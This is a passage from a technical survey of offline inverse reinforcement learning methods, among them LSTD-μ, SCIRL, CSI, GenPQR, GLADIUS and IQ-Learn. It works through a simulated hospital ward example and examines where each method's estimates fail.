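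$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mu^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big].$$

If the policy is random, the last term averages over its actions. Under the clinicians' policy, an unwell patient stays unwell with probability $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5=0.6$, and a stable patient becomes unwell with probability $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. Averaged over actions, the equations for the ward are

$$\mu(\text{unwell})=1+0.5\,\big(0.6\,\mu(\text{unwell})+0.4\,\mu(\text{stable})\big),$$
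$$\mu(\text{stable})=0.5\,\big(0.09\,\mu(\text{unwell})+0.91\,\mu(\text{stable})\big).$$

The solution is 1.46 from the unwell state and 0.12 from the stable one. If nobody ever treats, the probabilities become 1 and 0.1, and the solution is 2.00 and 0.18.

A real record contains transitions but not their probabilities, and it has too many states for one equation each. Least-squares temporal differences (LSTD), an older method for estimating values, deals with both problems. Let $\psi(s,a)$ be a second list of features, possibly the same as $\phi$, and approximate the feature expectations by $\hat\mu(s,a)=\zeta^\top\psi(s,a)$, where $\zeta$ is a matrix with one column for each reward feature. For entry $i$ of the record, write $\psi_i$ and $\phi_i$ for the features of the recorded state and action, and $\psi_i'=\psi(s_i',\pi(s_i'))$ for those of the next state with the action the candidate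 would choose there. LSTD-μ picks $\zeta$ so that the errors in the Bellman equation are uncorrelated with $\psi$ over the record:

$$\sum_i\psi_i\big(\phi_i+\gamma\,\zeta^\top\psi_i'-\zeta^\top\psi_i\big)^\top=0.$$

Collecting the terms in $\zeta$ gives a linear system:

$$A=\sum_i\psi_i(\psi_i-\gamma\psi_i')^\top,\qquad b=\sum_i\psi_i\phi_i^\top,\qquad \zeta=(A+\lambda I)^{-1}b.$$

The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The candidate policy affects the estimate only through $\psi_i'$. The recorded action can come from anyone, because the effect of an action does not depend on who chose it. All the features use the same matrix inverse, so estimating them takes about as much computation as estimating a single value function.

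If $\psi$ has one indicator for each state-action pair, the system reduces to the Bellman equation with counted frequencies. We can apply this to the 1,000 entries from the first section and the policy of never treating. The 12 entries in which an unwell patient went untreated give $12\mu-0.5\times12\mu=12$, so $\mu=2$ for unwell patients. Using this value, the 846 entries in which a stable patient went untreated, about 85 of which led to illness, give $\mu\approx0.18$ for stable patients. The 142 treatments do not affect either value.

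Estimating values for states alone, not for state-action pairs, requires correcting for the difference between the candidate policy and the policy that produced the record. *Off-policy Learning with Eligibility Traces* (2013) derives a version of LSTD that does this by multiplying terms by importance ratios. Each ratio is the probability of the recorded action under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the record. Hospital records rarely include the second probability, and LSTD-μ has the advantage of not needing it.

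Klein carries over an error bound from ordinary LSTD. One term measures how badly $\psi$ can represent the true expectations, and another shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of entries. The version that holds beyond the recorded entries requires data from the policy being evaluated, collected after that policy has reached its stationary distribution. It can therefore apply to estimates of the expert's own expectations, but not to estimates for another policy made from the expert's record.

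Klein compared LSTD-μ with an oracle that computed feature expectations from the simulator, using the task of balancing a simulated pendulum. The expert supplied 100 samples, or ten seconds of balancing, and a random policy supplied the rest of the record. Klein ran the max-margin loop 100 times with each method. As the random data grew, both versions improved at the same rate. Klein concluded that the shortage of data hurt the search for the best policy under each new reward before it hurt LSTD-μ. However, the random policy had covered the pendulum's states and actions well, and hospital records don't come from random treatment.

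### Reweighting recorded trajectories

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid finding a policy while they fit the weights. They look for a probability distribution $P$ over whole trajectories that stays as close as possible to the distribution $Q$ of some baseline policy, while its average features match the expert's to within a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ for each feature. Closeness means low relative entropy, $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\big(P(\tau)/Q(\tau)\big)$. Write $f_i^\tau$ for the discounted total of feature $i$ along trajectory $\tau$, and $\theta_i$ for its reward weight. The solution is

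$$P(\tau|\theta)\propto Q(\tau)\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau\Big).$$

The gradient for $\theta_i$ is the expert's average of feature $i$, minus its average under $P$, minus $\varepsilon_i$ with the sign of $\theta_i$. Computing the average under $P$ exactly would require the transition probabilities. Importance sampling estimates it from $N$ trajectories that some other policy $\pi$ produced, giving each one the weight

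$$\omega(\tau)=\frac{\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\exp\big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau\big)}{\sum_{\tau'}\frac{U(\tau')}{\pi(\tau')}\exp\big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^{\tau'}\big)}.$$

Here $U(\tau)$ and $\pi(\tau)$ are the probabilities of the trajectory's actions under the baseline and the sampling policy. The transition probabilities appear in both the target and the sampling distribution, so they cancel.

Suppose the diverse data come from the baseline policy itself and contain two patients, one never unwell and one always unwell, with discounted illness totals of 0 and 2. With a reward weight of −1 on illness, the patients get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the weighted average illness total is 0.24. The clinicians' average is 0.12, so the next step increases the penalty on illness.

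The formula gives as much weight to a patient who recovered by luck as to one who recovered because of treatment. In a ward where outcomes are partly random, the fitted distribution may be one that no policy could produce. Boularias and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum-entropy distribution they build on approximates a more complex one.

Each of the three tests gave the new method ten expert demonstrations. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, it learned a reward close to the expert's, and so did maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a learned transition model. On a 50-by-50 grid where moves often failed, the maximum-entropy method missed the large reward at the goal because its transition model was inaccurate, while the new method came close to the expert's reward with ten extra trajectories. The third test used a children's toy in which a player swings a ball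 on a string into a cup. The policy found with the learned reward succeeded every time after 1,000 sampled trajectories.

None of these tests was offline in the sense used here. The extra trajectories for the racetrack and the grid came from running a uniformly random policy in the simulator. The analyst also computed the final policies for both with the true transition probabilities, so the results show the quality of the reward, not of a policy learned from the record. With hospital data, the ratio $U/\pi$ requires an estimate of the probability of every recorded decision. Products of these ratios over a long stay vary enormously, a problem that also affects off-policy evaluation. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2014) classes the method among those that still use knowledge of the environment indirectly.

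### Successor features from a neural network

LSTD-μ can only represent feature expectations that are linear in $\psi$. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, replace the linear approximation with a neural network, the Deep Successor Feature Network. (Successor features are another name for feature expectations that start from a given state and action.) The network takes a state and an action and outputs the whole vector $\mu_\theta(s,a)$. Training moves it toward the target

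$$y=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mu_\theta(s',a')\big]$$

by minimising the squared error over the record, and stops when the error on held-out entries falls below a threshold. At the end of a trajectory the target is $\phi(s,a)$ alone. Each candidate policy needs its own round of training, because the target depends on $\pi$.

All the training data come from the expert. If a candidate policy behaves very differently, its feature expectations depend on states and actions that the record hardly contains, and Lee and colleagues warn that the loop may not converge. They therefore start from a policy close to the expert's. They first train a network to predict both the expert's action and the next state. Its action output is the starting policy, a behaviour clone rather than a random policy. Its shared hidden layers provide the reward features, so nobody has to write them by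 hand. The loop then cycles through the feature network, the max-margin step and a deep Q-network that finds a policy for the new reward.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on three standard control problems: driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a two-link arm. In each, they trained an expert online, recorded 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes, and did not use the simulator again during learning. Their method beat LSTD-μ and a classification-based method called SCIRL at every amount of data, and came near the expert's performance with about a tenth as much data. All three methods started from the same policy and features, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Lee and colleagues attribute the other methods' weaker results to their reliance on least squares, which left the equations underdetermined where the expert's data were narrow.

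The full method compares less favorably with its starting policy, a clone of the expert. The clone already did better than LSTD-μ and SCIRL, and the full method matched or exceeded it. The loop usually converged in fewer than five iterations, and one of its stopping rules halts it when the accuracy of predicting the expert's actions changes by less than five percentage points between rounds. With this starting point and stopping rule, the loop has little chance to move far from the clone. The results are therefore good evidence that some learned reward reproduces the expert's behavior, but weaker evidence that it is the expert's own reward. On hospital sepsis records, the loop failed to converge without the clone as its starting point.

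### How the estimates fail

The worst case is an action that the expert never took. Take the previous section's variant of the ward, where clinicians treated every unwell patient and no stable one. The row of $A$ for leaving an unwell patient untreated is then all zeros, and so is that row of $b$. The constant $\lambda$ makes the system solvable anyway, and the solution for the missing pair is 0. Never treating then appears to lead to no illness from either state, although the true values are 2.00 and 0.18. The max-margin step would give illness a positive weight, because the clinicians would appear to accept more illness than they need to.

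Klein says plainly that no formally correct remedy exists without data on the missing actions, and proposes a heuristic. It assumes that a wrong action costs the expert one step, after which things continue as they would have:

$$\hat\mu(s,a)=\gamma\,\hat\mu(s,a_E)\quad\text{for every action }a\text{ other than the expert's }a_E.$$

Klein illustrates the heuristic with a driving instructor's car, in which the passenger briefly nudges the wheel and the driver corrects it. In the ward example, the heuristic gives the exact value, 0.06, for treating a stable patient. For leaving an unwell patient untreated, it gives 0.69 instead of the true 1.69, because it omits the illness during the step without treatment. Treating the patient has an expectation of 1.38, so the heuristic would wrongly imply that patients are ill for less time if they wait. The heuristic suits tasks where small errors are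 harmless.

When the action occurs only rarely in the record, the estimate can be computed but is fragile. If a clerk miscoded one of the 12 untreated unwell patients as recovered, the clinicians' estimated expectation from the unwell state would drop from 1.46 to 1.45, but the estimate for never treating would drop from 2.00 to 1.86. The further a candidate policy is from the expert's, the fewer entries determine its estimate. Lagoudakis and Parr (2001) noted this weakness in *Model-free least-squares policy iteration*, where they found that LSTD's approximations depend strongly on how often each state appears in the data.

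Some failures can be detected without a trial. With a discount of 0.5, the expected number of unwell steps must be between 0 and 2, so an estimate of −0.4 or 3 is wrong. An estimate that changes a lot when the analyst changes $\lambda$ or leaves out a tenth of the patients rests on too little data. Lee and colleagues monitor the held-out error and the accuracy of the predicted actions, since there is no simulator to correct a loop that diverges. But the spurious 0 for never treating passes the range check and hardly changes with $\lambda$, so the analyst also has to count the entries that support each action the candidate would take.

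The choice of features is harder to check. Yue and colleagues attribute the poor offline performance of earlier model-based methods partly to their need for full knowledge of the reward features. In the ball-and-cup test, Boularias and colleagues built 290 features from positions, velocities, distances and an angle, spread over ten time windows. One of the underlying signals was whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the measure of success. Few analysts of hospital records can count on having the measure of success among their features. A network can learn features without hand design, but a clinician can't interpret a weight on one of 128 hidden units.

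A bad choice of features sometimes shows up in the fit, as when no weight on the single feature could satisfy the constraints, but often it doesn't. The ward's two penalties, 11.4 and 3.1, reproduce both treatment rates perfectly. Two weights will usually fit two rates, so the good fit doesn't show whether the penalty for treatment is the same for unwell and stable patients.

### When to choose this route

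Feature matching makes most sense when clinicians or other experts can name a modest number of things that matter, the analyst wants weights to show them, and the data are diverse enough to include actions the expert avoided. LSTD-μ is then the natural first choice because it requires solving only one linear system for each candidate policy, and the analyst can trace its failures to particular entries. Relative Entropy IRL suits records with short trajectories and a known probability for each decision, for instance because a protocol randomised treatment. The successor-feature network is better suited to long lists of measurements without obvious features, provided that a behavioural clone already predicts the expert's actions well.

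All three assume one set of weights for everyone in the expert data. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) drops that assumption for students using a tutoring system. Its method sorts demonstrations into groups with different rewards while learning a policy for each group, and it predicted the students' decisions better than other apprenticeship-learning methods. A record that pools several hospitals, or surgeons and physicians, probably needs the same kind of grouping before anyone averages its features.

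## Turning reward recovery into classification and regression

The feature-matching methods of the previous section search for a new policy whenever the reward weights change. Another family of methods avoids this search by treating the demonstrations as labelled examples, each pairing a state with the expert's action. A classifier that scores every action and picks the highest has the same form as an optimal policy, which picks the action with the highest long-run value $Q(s,a)$. The methods below train such a classifier and recover a reward from its scores. They differ mainly in how they use the next states, which an ordinary classifier does not use.

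### A classifier whose weights are the reward

The first of them, SCIRL (structured classification-based inverse reinforcement learning), dates from 2012. Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, use the fact that if the reward is $w\cdot\phi$, the expert's long-run value for an action is $w\cdot\mu^E(s,a)$, where $\mu^E(s,a)$ stands for the expert's feature expectations from that state and action onwards. If the expert is optimal, the expert's own action has the highest such value in every state. The method therefore has three steps:

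1. Estimate $\mu^E(s,a)$, for instance with LSTD-μ.
2. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the scores $w\cdot\hat\mu^E(s,a)$.
3. Take the classifier's weights $w$ as the reward weights.

The classifier needs feature expectations for the expert alone, so no rival policies come into it. It does need an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. The variant of the ward in which clinicians treat every unwell patient and no stable one fits that condition. With the features "patient is unwell" and "patient is treated", the expectations are:

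| State and action | Unwell steps | Treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, wait (chosen) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Stable, treat | 0.063 | 1.063 |
| Unwell, wait | 1.688 | 0.688 |
| Unwell, treat (chosen) | 1.375 | 1.375 |

The classifier classifies both states correctly whenever the penalty for an unwell step is between 2.2 and 15 times the penalty for a treatment. The smallest weights that separate the chosen actions from the others by a margin of 1 are a penalty of 6.5 for an unwell step and 1.5 for a treatment.

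The two rows that the clinicians never chose have to come from diverse data. Without such data, Klein and colleagues fall back on the one-step-delay heuristic from the previous section, which in the ward example sets each unchosen row to half of the chosen row for the same state. The classifier still gets both states right, but any two weights with a positive sum now achieve this. The smallest weights that meet the margin give a reward of 8 for every unwell step and another 8 for every treatment, so the recovered reward favours illness even though the classification is perfect.

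Klein and colleagues prove an error bound for the version without the heuristic. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the share of the expert's states that the classifier gets wrong and $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ the error in the scores caused by misestimated feature expectations. The expert's average loss against the best policy for the learned reward $R$ is then at most

$$\frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar\varepsilon_Q+\varepsilon_c\,\frac{2\gamma\lVert R\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

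The factor $C_f$ measures how much more often other policies could visit a state than the expert does, and it is infinite if they can reach states that the expert never visits. With a discount of 0.9, exact feature expectations and 1% of states misclassified, the bound is $1.8\,C_f$ times the largest reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes the left-hand side of the bound zero, but it corresponds to a classifier with zero weights, which would choose actions at random, so training is very unlikely to return it.

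The bound guarantees that the expert does nearly as well as possible under the learned reward, but not that a policy optimised on that reward does well under the expert's true reward. In *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared this bound with one for plain classification. A classifier trained on the expert's distribution of states loses at most $2\lVert R\rVert_\infty\varepsilon_c/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the true reward, with no factor like $C_f$. They concluded that, on theory alone, estimating a reward only adds errors.

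Their experiments, on random decision problems with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, were less discouraging. They optimised each learned reward with the true transition probabilities. Plain classification performed well when the expert's reward was drawn separately for every state and action. When the reward was sparse, or depended only on the state, classification did poorly and SCIRL could do much better. A sparse reward makes the right action depend on distant consequences, which a classifier does not use. The advantage of learning a reward grew when they changed the transition probabilities after training.

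Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL on a simulated three-lane highway, with a discount of 0.9 and an expert whose reward favoured speed and punished collisions and leaving the road. SCIRL received between 9 and 400 transitions, all from the expert, so it relied on the heuristic, which suits driving far better than it suits the ward. After about 100 transitions it matched a version of Abbeel and Ng's method that computed everything exactly from the simulator's model, and it ran roughly a hundred times faster. A plain classifier with 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten.

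### Classifying first, computing the reward afterwards

SCIRL still needs someone to choose the features. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, removed the feature expectations with a method called CSI, which splits the problem into two ordinary supervised-learning tasks. The analyst trains any score-based classifier on the expert's choices and treats its scores $q(s,a)$ as long-run values. The Bellman equation, solved for the reward, then gives one number per entry of the record:

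$$\hat r_i=q(s_i,a_i)-\gamma\max_a q(s_i',a).$$

Regressing the $\hat r_i$ on the states and actions gives the reward function. Each $\hat r_i$ depends on a single sampled next state, but the regression averages out this randomness across entries.

In the ward with consistent clinicians, suppose the classifier scores 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the other. Every expert entry then gets $1-0.5\times1=0.5$. If diverse data include unwell patients who went untreated, those entries get $0-0.5=-0.5$. The resulting reward records which actions to copy. This happens because a classifier only compares actions within a state, so it leaves the level of the scores in each state undetermined. A different level would change the computed rewards by a shaping term. The levels the classifier happens to produce therefore determine which of these rewards CSI returns.

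An action that never occurs in the record has no $\hat r_i$, so the regression has no target for it. A regression tree, for example, might put the untreated unwell patients in the same leaf as the treated ones and return 0.5 for both. The CSI paper also used heuristics when the record contained only the expert's transitions, and reported that CSI then compared well with other methods on the highway and on a task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. One cautious choice is to give unseen actions a reward below all those computed from the record, which discourages a later policy from taking them. This reflects the analyst's belief that the expert had a reason to avoid those actions, which the record can't confirm.

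Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, combined the two tasks in a variant called RCAL, which needs no hand-chosen features. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_E}\sum_i\Big(\max_a\big[q(s_i,a)+l(s_i,a)\big]-q(s_i,a_i)\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{N_P}\sum_j\Big|q(s_j,a_j)-\gamma\max_a q(s_j',a)\Big|.$$

The first sum runs over the expert's $N_E$ entries and penalises scores that put another action within a margin $l$ of the expert's. The second runs over all $N_P$ entries, including diverse ones, and penalises the size of the reward that the scores imply. This penalty reflects the assumption that the expert's true reward is zero almost everywhere. Boosting builds $q$ by adding small classification trees one at a time, and the trees take the place of features. RCAL returns a policy and leaves the reward implicit. It has no error bound,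 and training may stop at a poor solution because the objective isn't convex.

RCAL's tests show how much optimising a recovered reward can hurt performance offline. On the same highway simulator, Piot and colleagues gave every method only five expert trajectories and used least-squares policy iteration, an offline algorithm, to turn the inverse methods' rewards into policies. The algorithm failed to converge, so SCIRL did badly, while RCAL did better than a boosted classifier without the reward penalty. After they added 100 random trajectories of ten steps each, SCIRL and RCAL performed about equally well, though RCAL used 30 trees and SCIRL 3,645 features. On 100 random decision problems, RCAL beat the boosted classifier only slightly with expert data alone, but by a wide margin when random data were added.

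### Action probabilities and repeated regression

CSI leaves the level of the scores in each state to chance. A classifier that estimates probabilities, together with an explicit normalisation, fixes that level. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops this idea into a method called GenPQR, a generalisation of the 2020 method DeepPQR. It assumes the soft-optimal expert from the first section and asks the analyst to state, for each state, a weighted average of the rewards:

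$$\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

The analyst chooses the weights $\mu$ and the values $g$. Fixing an anchor action's reward at 0 is the special case where $\mu$ puts all its weight on that action and $g$ is 0. The estimator then works as follows.

1. Fit a probabilistic classifier to the expert's choices and take $\hat u(s,a)=\log\hat\pi(a|s)$.
2. Start from $\hat Q=0$. For each entry, compute the target
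$$y_i=\hat u(s_i,a_i)-g(s_i)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s_i')\,\hat Q(s_i',a'),$$
regress $y_i$ on $(s_i,a_i)$ to get a new $\hat Q$, and repeat until it stops changing.
3. Compute $\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s)\hat Q(s,a')+g(s)$.

Step 2 is fitted Q-evaluation, a standard procedure for estimating how a known policy would perform. Here it is applied to the artificial policy $\mu$, with $\hat u-g$ as the reward. On the original ward, with waiting as the anchor, the reward for treating an unwell patient is 1.39 after one round of regression, 1.76 after two and 1.93 after three, and it converges to 2.07. This matches the result of the earlier inversion, but the regressions don't require an estimate of the transition probabilities.

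Changing the normalisation only requires repeating steps 2 and 3. For the original clinicians, three choices give:

| State and action | Waiting has reward 0 | Rewards average 0 in each state | Average matches outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, wait | 0 | +1.11 | +0.30 |
| Stable, treat | −2.06 | −1.11 | −2.06 |
| Unwell, wait | 0 | −0.64 | −3.00 |
| Unwell, treat | +2.07 | +0.64 | −2.43 |

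The last column supposes that a second dataset gives the average outcome under the same clinicians, 0.06 for stable patients and −2.54 for unwell ones, but does not record treatments. Setting $\mu$ to the clinicians' policy and $g$ to these averages selects the shifted reward from the section on what can be learned from the record. Outcome data would be the most convincing normalisation in medicine, since they replace a guess about one action with a measurement. But the measurements have to be on the reward's scale, so an analyst with outcomes in days of survival must also know how many days correspond to one unit of reward.

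As long as the transitions and the discount stay the same, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits the behaviour, including $\log\pi$ itself, so the choice of normalisation does not affect it. For example, starting from a stable patient, always treating has a value 4.12 lower than never treating under both the first column and $\log\pi$. An analyst who only wants to rank policies on the existing ward can therefore stop after step 1 and skip the regressions.

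The error bound for GenPQR separates mistakes in the classifier from mistakes in the regressions. If both are flexible models with complexities $d_U$ and $d_F$, it is roughly

$$\lVert\hat r-r\rVert\lesssim\frac{\sqrt{C_{\mu/\pi}C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_F+\sqrt{\frac{d_F}{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{\frac{d_U}{n}}\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries, $p$ is the lowest probability of any action, and $\varepsilon_F$ measures how poorly the regression model can represent its targets. $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is the largest ratio between the normalisation's weight on an action and the expert's probability of taking it, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ also accounts for mismatches between the states visited. In the ward, $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is 5 with waiting as the anchor, 10 with treatment as the anchor, and 1 for outcome data. The anchor should therefore be an action the expert takes often in every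 state.

The experiments used DeepPQR's simulated environment, which has continuous states and an anchor whose true reward is zero. DeepPQR learns the value of the anchor only from entries where the expert took it, whereas GenPQR's regressions use all entries. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. When the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In a test with 20 actions, adding outcome data from 5,000 further trajectories cut GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21, but adding data from 100 did not measurably reduce it.

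These figures come from a favourable setting. The transitions were deterministic, unlike those of real patients, and the direct comparisons with DeepPQR estimated action probabilities with an adversarial method that ordinarily needs to run its policy in the environment. The test with outcome data estimated them with plain behaviour cloning, as an analyst with only recorded data would.

### The double-sampling bias

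Each round of fitted Q-evaluation passes its approximation errors on to the next. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, point to results showing that such repeated fitting can diverge even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the answer. They prefer to choose $Q$ by minimising one fixed loss. Write $V_Q(s)$ for the smoothed maximum of $Q$ in state $s$, and $a_s$ for the anchor action. Their objective is

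$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a|s)+\mathbf{1}\{a=a_s\}\big(r(s,a_s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_Q(s')]-Q(s,a_s)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the behaviour cloning loss, which fixes the differences in Q-value between actions. The second is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation for the anchor, which fixes the level of the Q-values in each state. Recovering a reward is harder than imitation in the sense that every solution to the combined problem also solves the cloning problem, but most solutions to the cloning problem don't satisfy the Bellman equation for the anchor.

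The difficulty is the expectation inside the square. The record shows one next state for each entry, and the obvious substitute for $\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')]$ is the value of that state. Kang derives what this does. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[(r+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q)^2\big]=\big(r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')]-Q\big)^2+\gamma^2\operatorname{Var}\big(V_Q(s')\big).$$

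The extra term is the double-sampling bias. It depends on $Q$, so minimising the left-hand side favours values that vary little between possible next states, whether or not they are correct. More data does not reduce this bias. RCAL's penalty has a related flaw, because the average absolute value of the one-sample reward estimates is never smaller than the absolute value of the true reward.

The ward example shows how much this can distort the recovered reward. Under the anchored reward, a stable patient who waits moves to a state worth 0.48 nine times in ten and to one worth 3.22 otherwise. The variance of the next state's value is 0.67, so the correct values have an average squared error of 0.17 on these entries, although their true Bellman error is zero. If the analyst keeps the recorded treatment rates and chooses the two state values to minimise the one-sample error over the clinicians'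 distribution of entries, the value of the unwell state drops from 3.22 to 0.73. The reward for treating an unwell patient drops from 2.07 to 0.25, so the analyst would conclude that the clinicians hardly cared whether unwell patients received treatment.

Two independent next states for the same state and action would remove the bias. In the ward, the analyst could average over the hundreds of entries that share a state and action, but no two real patients have the same dozens of measurements. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the bias by holding the previous $\hat Q$ fixed while it fits the new one, so the variance of the target is a constant that the fit cannot reduce.

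Kang and colleagues keep the direct loss and subtract the variance, in a method named GLADIUS. A second function $\zeta(s,a)$ estimates the average next value, and its own prediction error is the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(V_Q(s')\big)=\min_\zeta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a))^2\big].$$

Training alternates between two neural networks. One step trains $\zeta$ to predict $V_Q(s')$, and the next trains $Q$ to minimize the cloning loss plus the squared one-sample error minus $\gamma^2$ times the prediction error of $\zeta$. After training, the reward is $\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\gamma\hat\zeta(s,a)$. In the ward example, the uncorrected Bellman loss is 0.142 at the true values and 0.023 at the wrong ones. The correction reduces these losses to 0 and 0.019, so the true values now have the lower loss.

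The correction depends on $\zeta$ predicting an average. If the network memorises the next value of every training entry, its prediction error on the training set falls to zero, so the correction subtracts nothing and the bias returns. An analyst should therefore compare the error of $\zeta$ on held-out patients with its error on the training set.

Kang and colleagues prove that training converges to the true $Q$ if the networks can represent the solution. Their proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum, so training can't stall at a false minimum. The statistical error shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ in the number of data entries and the optimisation error as $T^{-1/4}$ in the number of steps, so halving them takes four times the data and sixteen times the steps, respectively. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice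 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives faster rates for the same method, $1/N$ and $1/T$. If the survey's rates are for squared error, that would explain the difference in the $N$ rate but not in the $T$ rate.

The result covers only states that the expert reaches. Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on simulations of Rust's bus-engine problem, including a version with a very large state space, and report that it matched or outperformed the existing methods. These simulations do not show how it behaves when the expert breaks the model's assumptions, as clinicians will.

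### How a broken assumption shows in the reward

GenPQR and GLADIUS both assume that the expert is soft-optimal, that the analyst's normalisation is right and that the expert takes every action with positive probability. The last assumption is the easiest to check. If every unwell patient in the data was treated, $\log\hat\pi$ for waiting is minus infinity, and software usually replaces the zero probability with a small floor. With waiting as the anchor, a floor of 1% gives a reward of 6.64 for treating an unwell patient, and a floor of 0.1% gives 10.00. If refitting with a different floor changes the reward, the reward comes from the software setting rather than from the clinicians' behaviour.

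Rare actions cause a milder version of the same problem. In the ward's 1,000 entries, 12 unwell patients went untreated. If clinicians had treated three of them, the estimated rate of waiting would be 15% instead of 20%, and the reward for treatment would be 2.55 instead of 2.07. Resampling patients and refitting shows how much these estimates vary.

A violation of soft-optimality doesn't worsen the fit, because there is a reward that reproduces any given set of positive choice probabilities. Suppose the clinicians want to treat 90% of unwell patients, but staff shortages reduce the figure to 80%. The method still matches 80% exactly, but it gives a reward of 2.07 instead of the 3.20 that corresponds to the clinicians' preferences, so the shortage looks like a weaker preference for treatment. If the record includes staffing levels, fitting the reward separately for well-staffed and short-staffed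 days would reveal the problem, provided patients respond to treatment the same way on both.

A wrong normalisation doesn't show in the fit either. It may produce odd entries, such as the anchored reward's neutral value for leaving an unwell patient alone, and comparing several defensible normalisations shows which findings depend on the choice. In all three columns of the ward's table, treating an unwell patient has a higher reward than waiting, and treating a stable patient has a lower one. However, the advantage of treating an unwell patient ranges from 0.57 to 2.07, so a claim about how much the clinicians value treatment would depend on the normalisation.

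### When to choose this route

GenPQR is the sensible first choice for an analyst with a discrete set of treatments, a large record and a defensible normalisation. Its classifier and regressions are standard tools, each can be checked on held-out patients, and switching normalisations is easy. GLADIUS is worth the extra effort when the fitted Q-evaluation oscillates or diverges, or when the estimates change a great deal with the regression model. It has a stronger convergence proof, but training two networks against each other is harder to diagnose. SCIRL is useful when clinicians can name the features that matter and their decisions are close to consistent, because it produces weights that they can read and dispute. It needs diverse data for the actions clinicians avoid.

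Methods based on action probabilities are poorly suited to experts who almost never deviate, as in a protocol-driven ward, because the recovered reward then depends on a few entries or on a minimum probability set in the software. To predict the effect of a change in incentives, Kang and colleagues suggest adding the change to the recovered reward, writing the result into every entry and running offline reinforcement learning on the record. A new drug also changes the transitions, so predicting its effect requires a model of how patients respond to it, which neither GenPQR nor GLADIUS provides.

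## Reading the reward off a learned value function

Unlike GenPQR and GLADIUS, the three methods in this section don't need the analyst to specify a normalisation, such as an action whose reward is known. They train a function $Q$ for the long-run values, take the policy from its softmax, and get the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation. The expert's behaviour still leaves one number per state undetermined, and the three methods choose that number in different ways.

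### IQ-Learn

In the contest from the first section, one side adjusts a reward and the other searches for the best policy under it. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replace both with a single function. The inverse soft Bellman operator turns any $Q$ into a reward, with $V_Q(s)$ again the smoothed maximum of its values in state $s$:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_Q(s')].$$

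By construction, $Q$ solves the soft Bellman equation for $r_Q$. Its softmax $\pi_Q$ is therefore already the best policy for that reward, and the search for a policy disappears. What remains is a maximisation over $Q$:

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\phi(r_Q)]-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_Q}}[r_Q]+H(\pi_Q)\big).$$

The concave function $\phi$ restrains the reward. The usual choice is $\phi(x)=x-x^2/4\alpha$, which penalises large rewards more heavily when $\alpha$ is small.

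The bracket is the part that needs states outside the record, because it averages over the states that the learned policy would visit. Garg and colleagues remove it in two steps. Along a trajectory, the values $V_Q(s)-\gamma V_Q(s')$ telescope, so the bracket equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the average $V_Q$ of the starting states. Those are in the record, but training on them alone led to overfitting. The same telescoping works for any policy with the same starting states, including the expert, so the average of $V_Q(s)-\gamma V_Q(s')$ over the expert's entries can stand in for the bracket. Substituting it gives the offline objective:

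$$\min_Q\;-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)\big]+\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\gamma V_Q(s'))^2\big].$$

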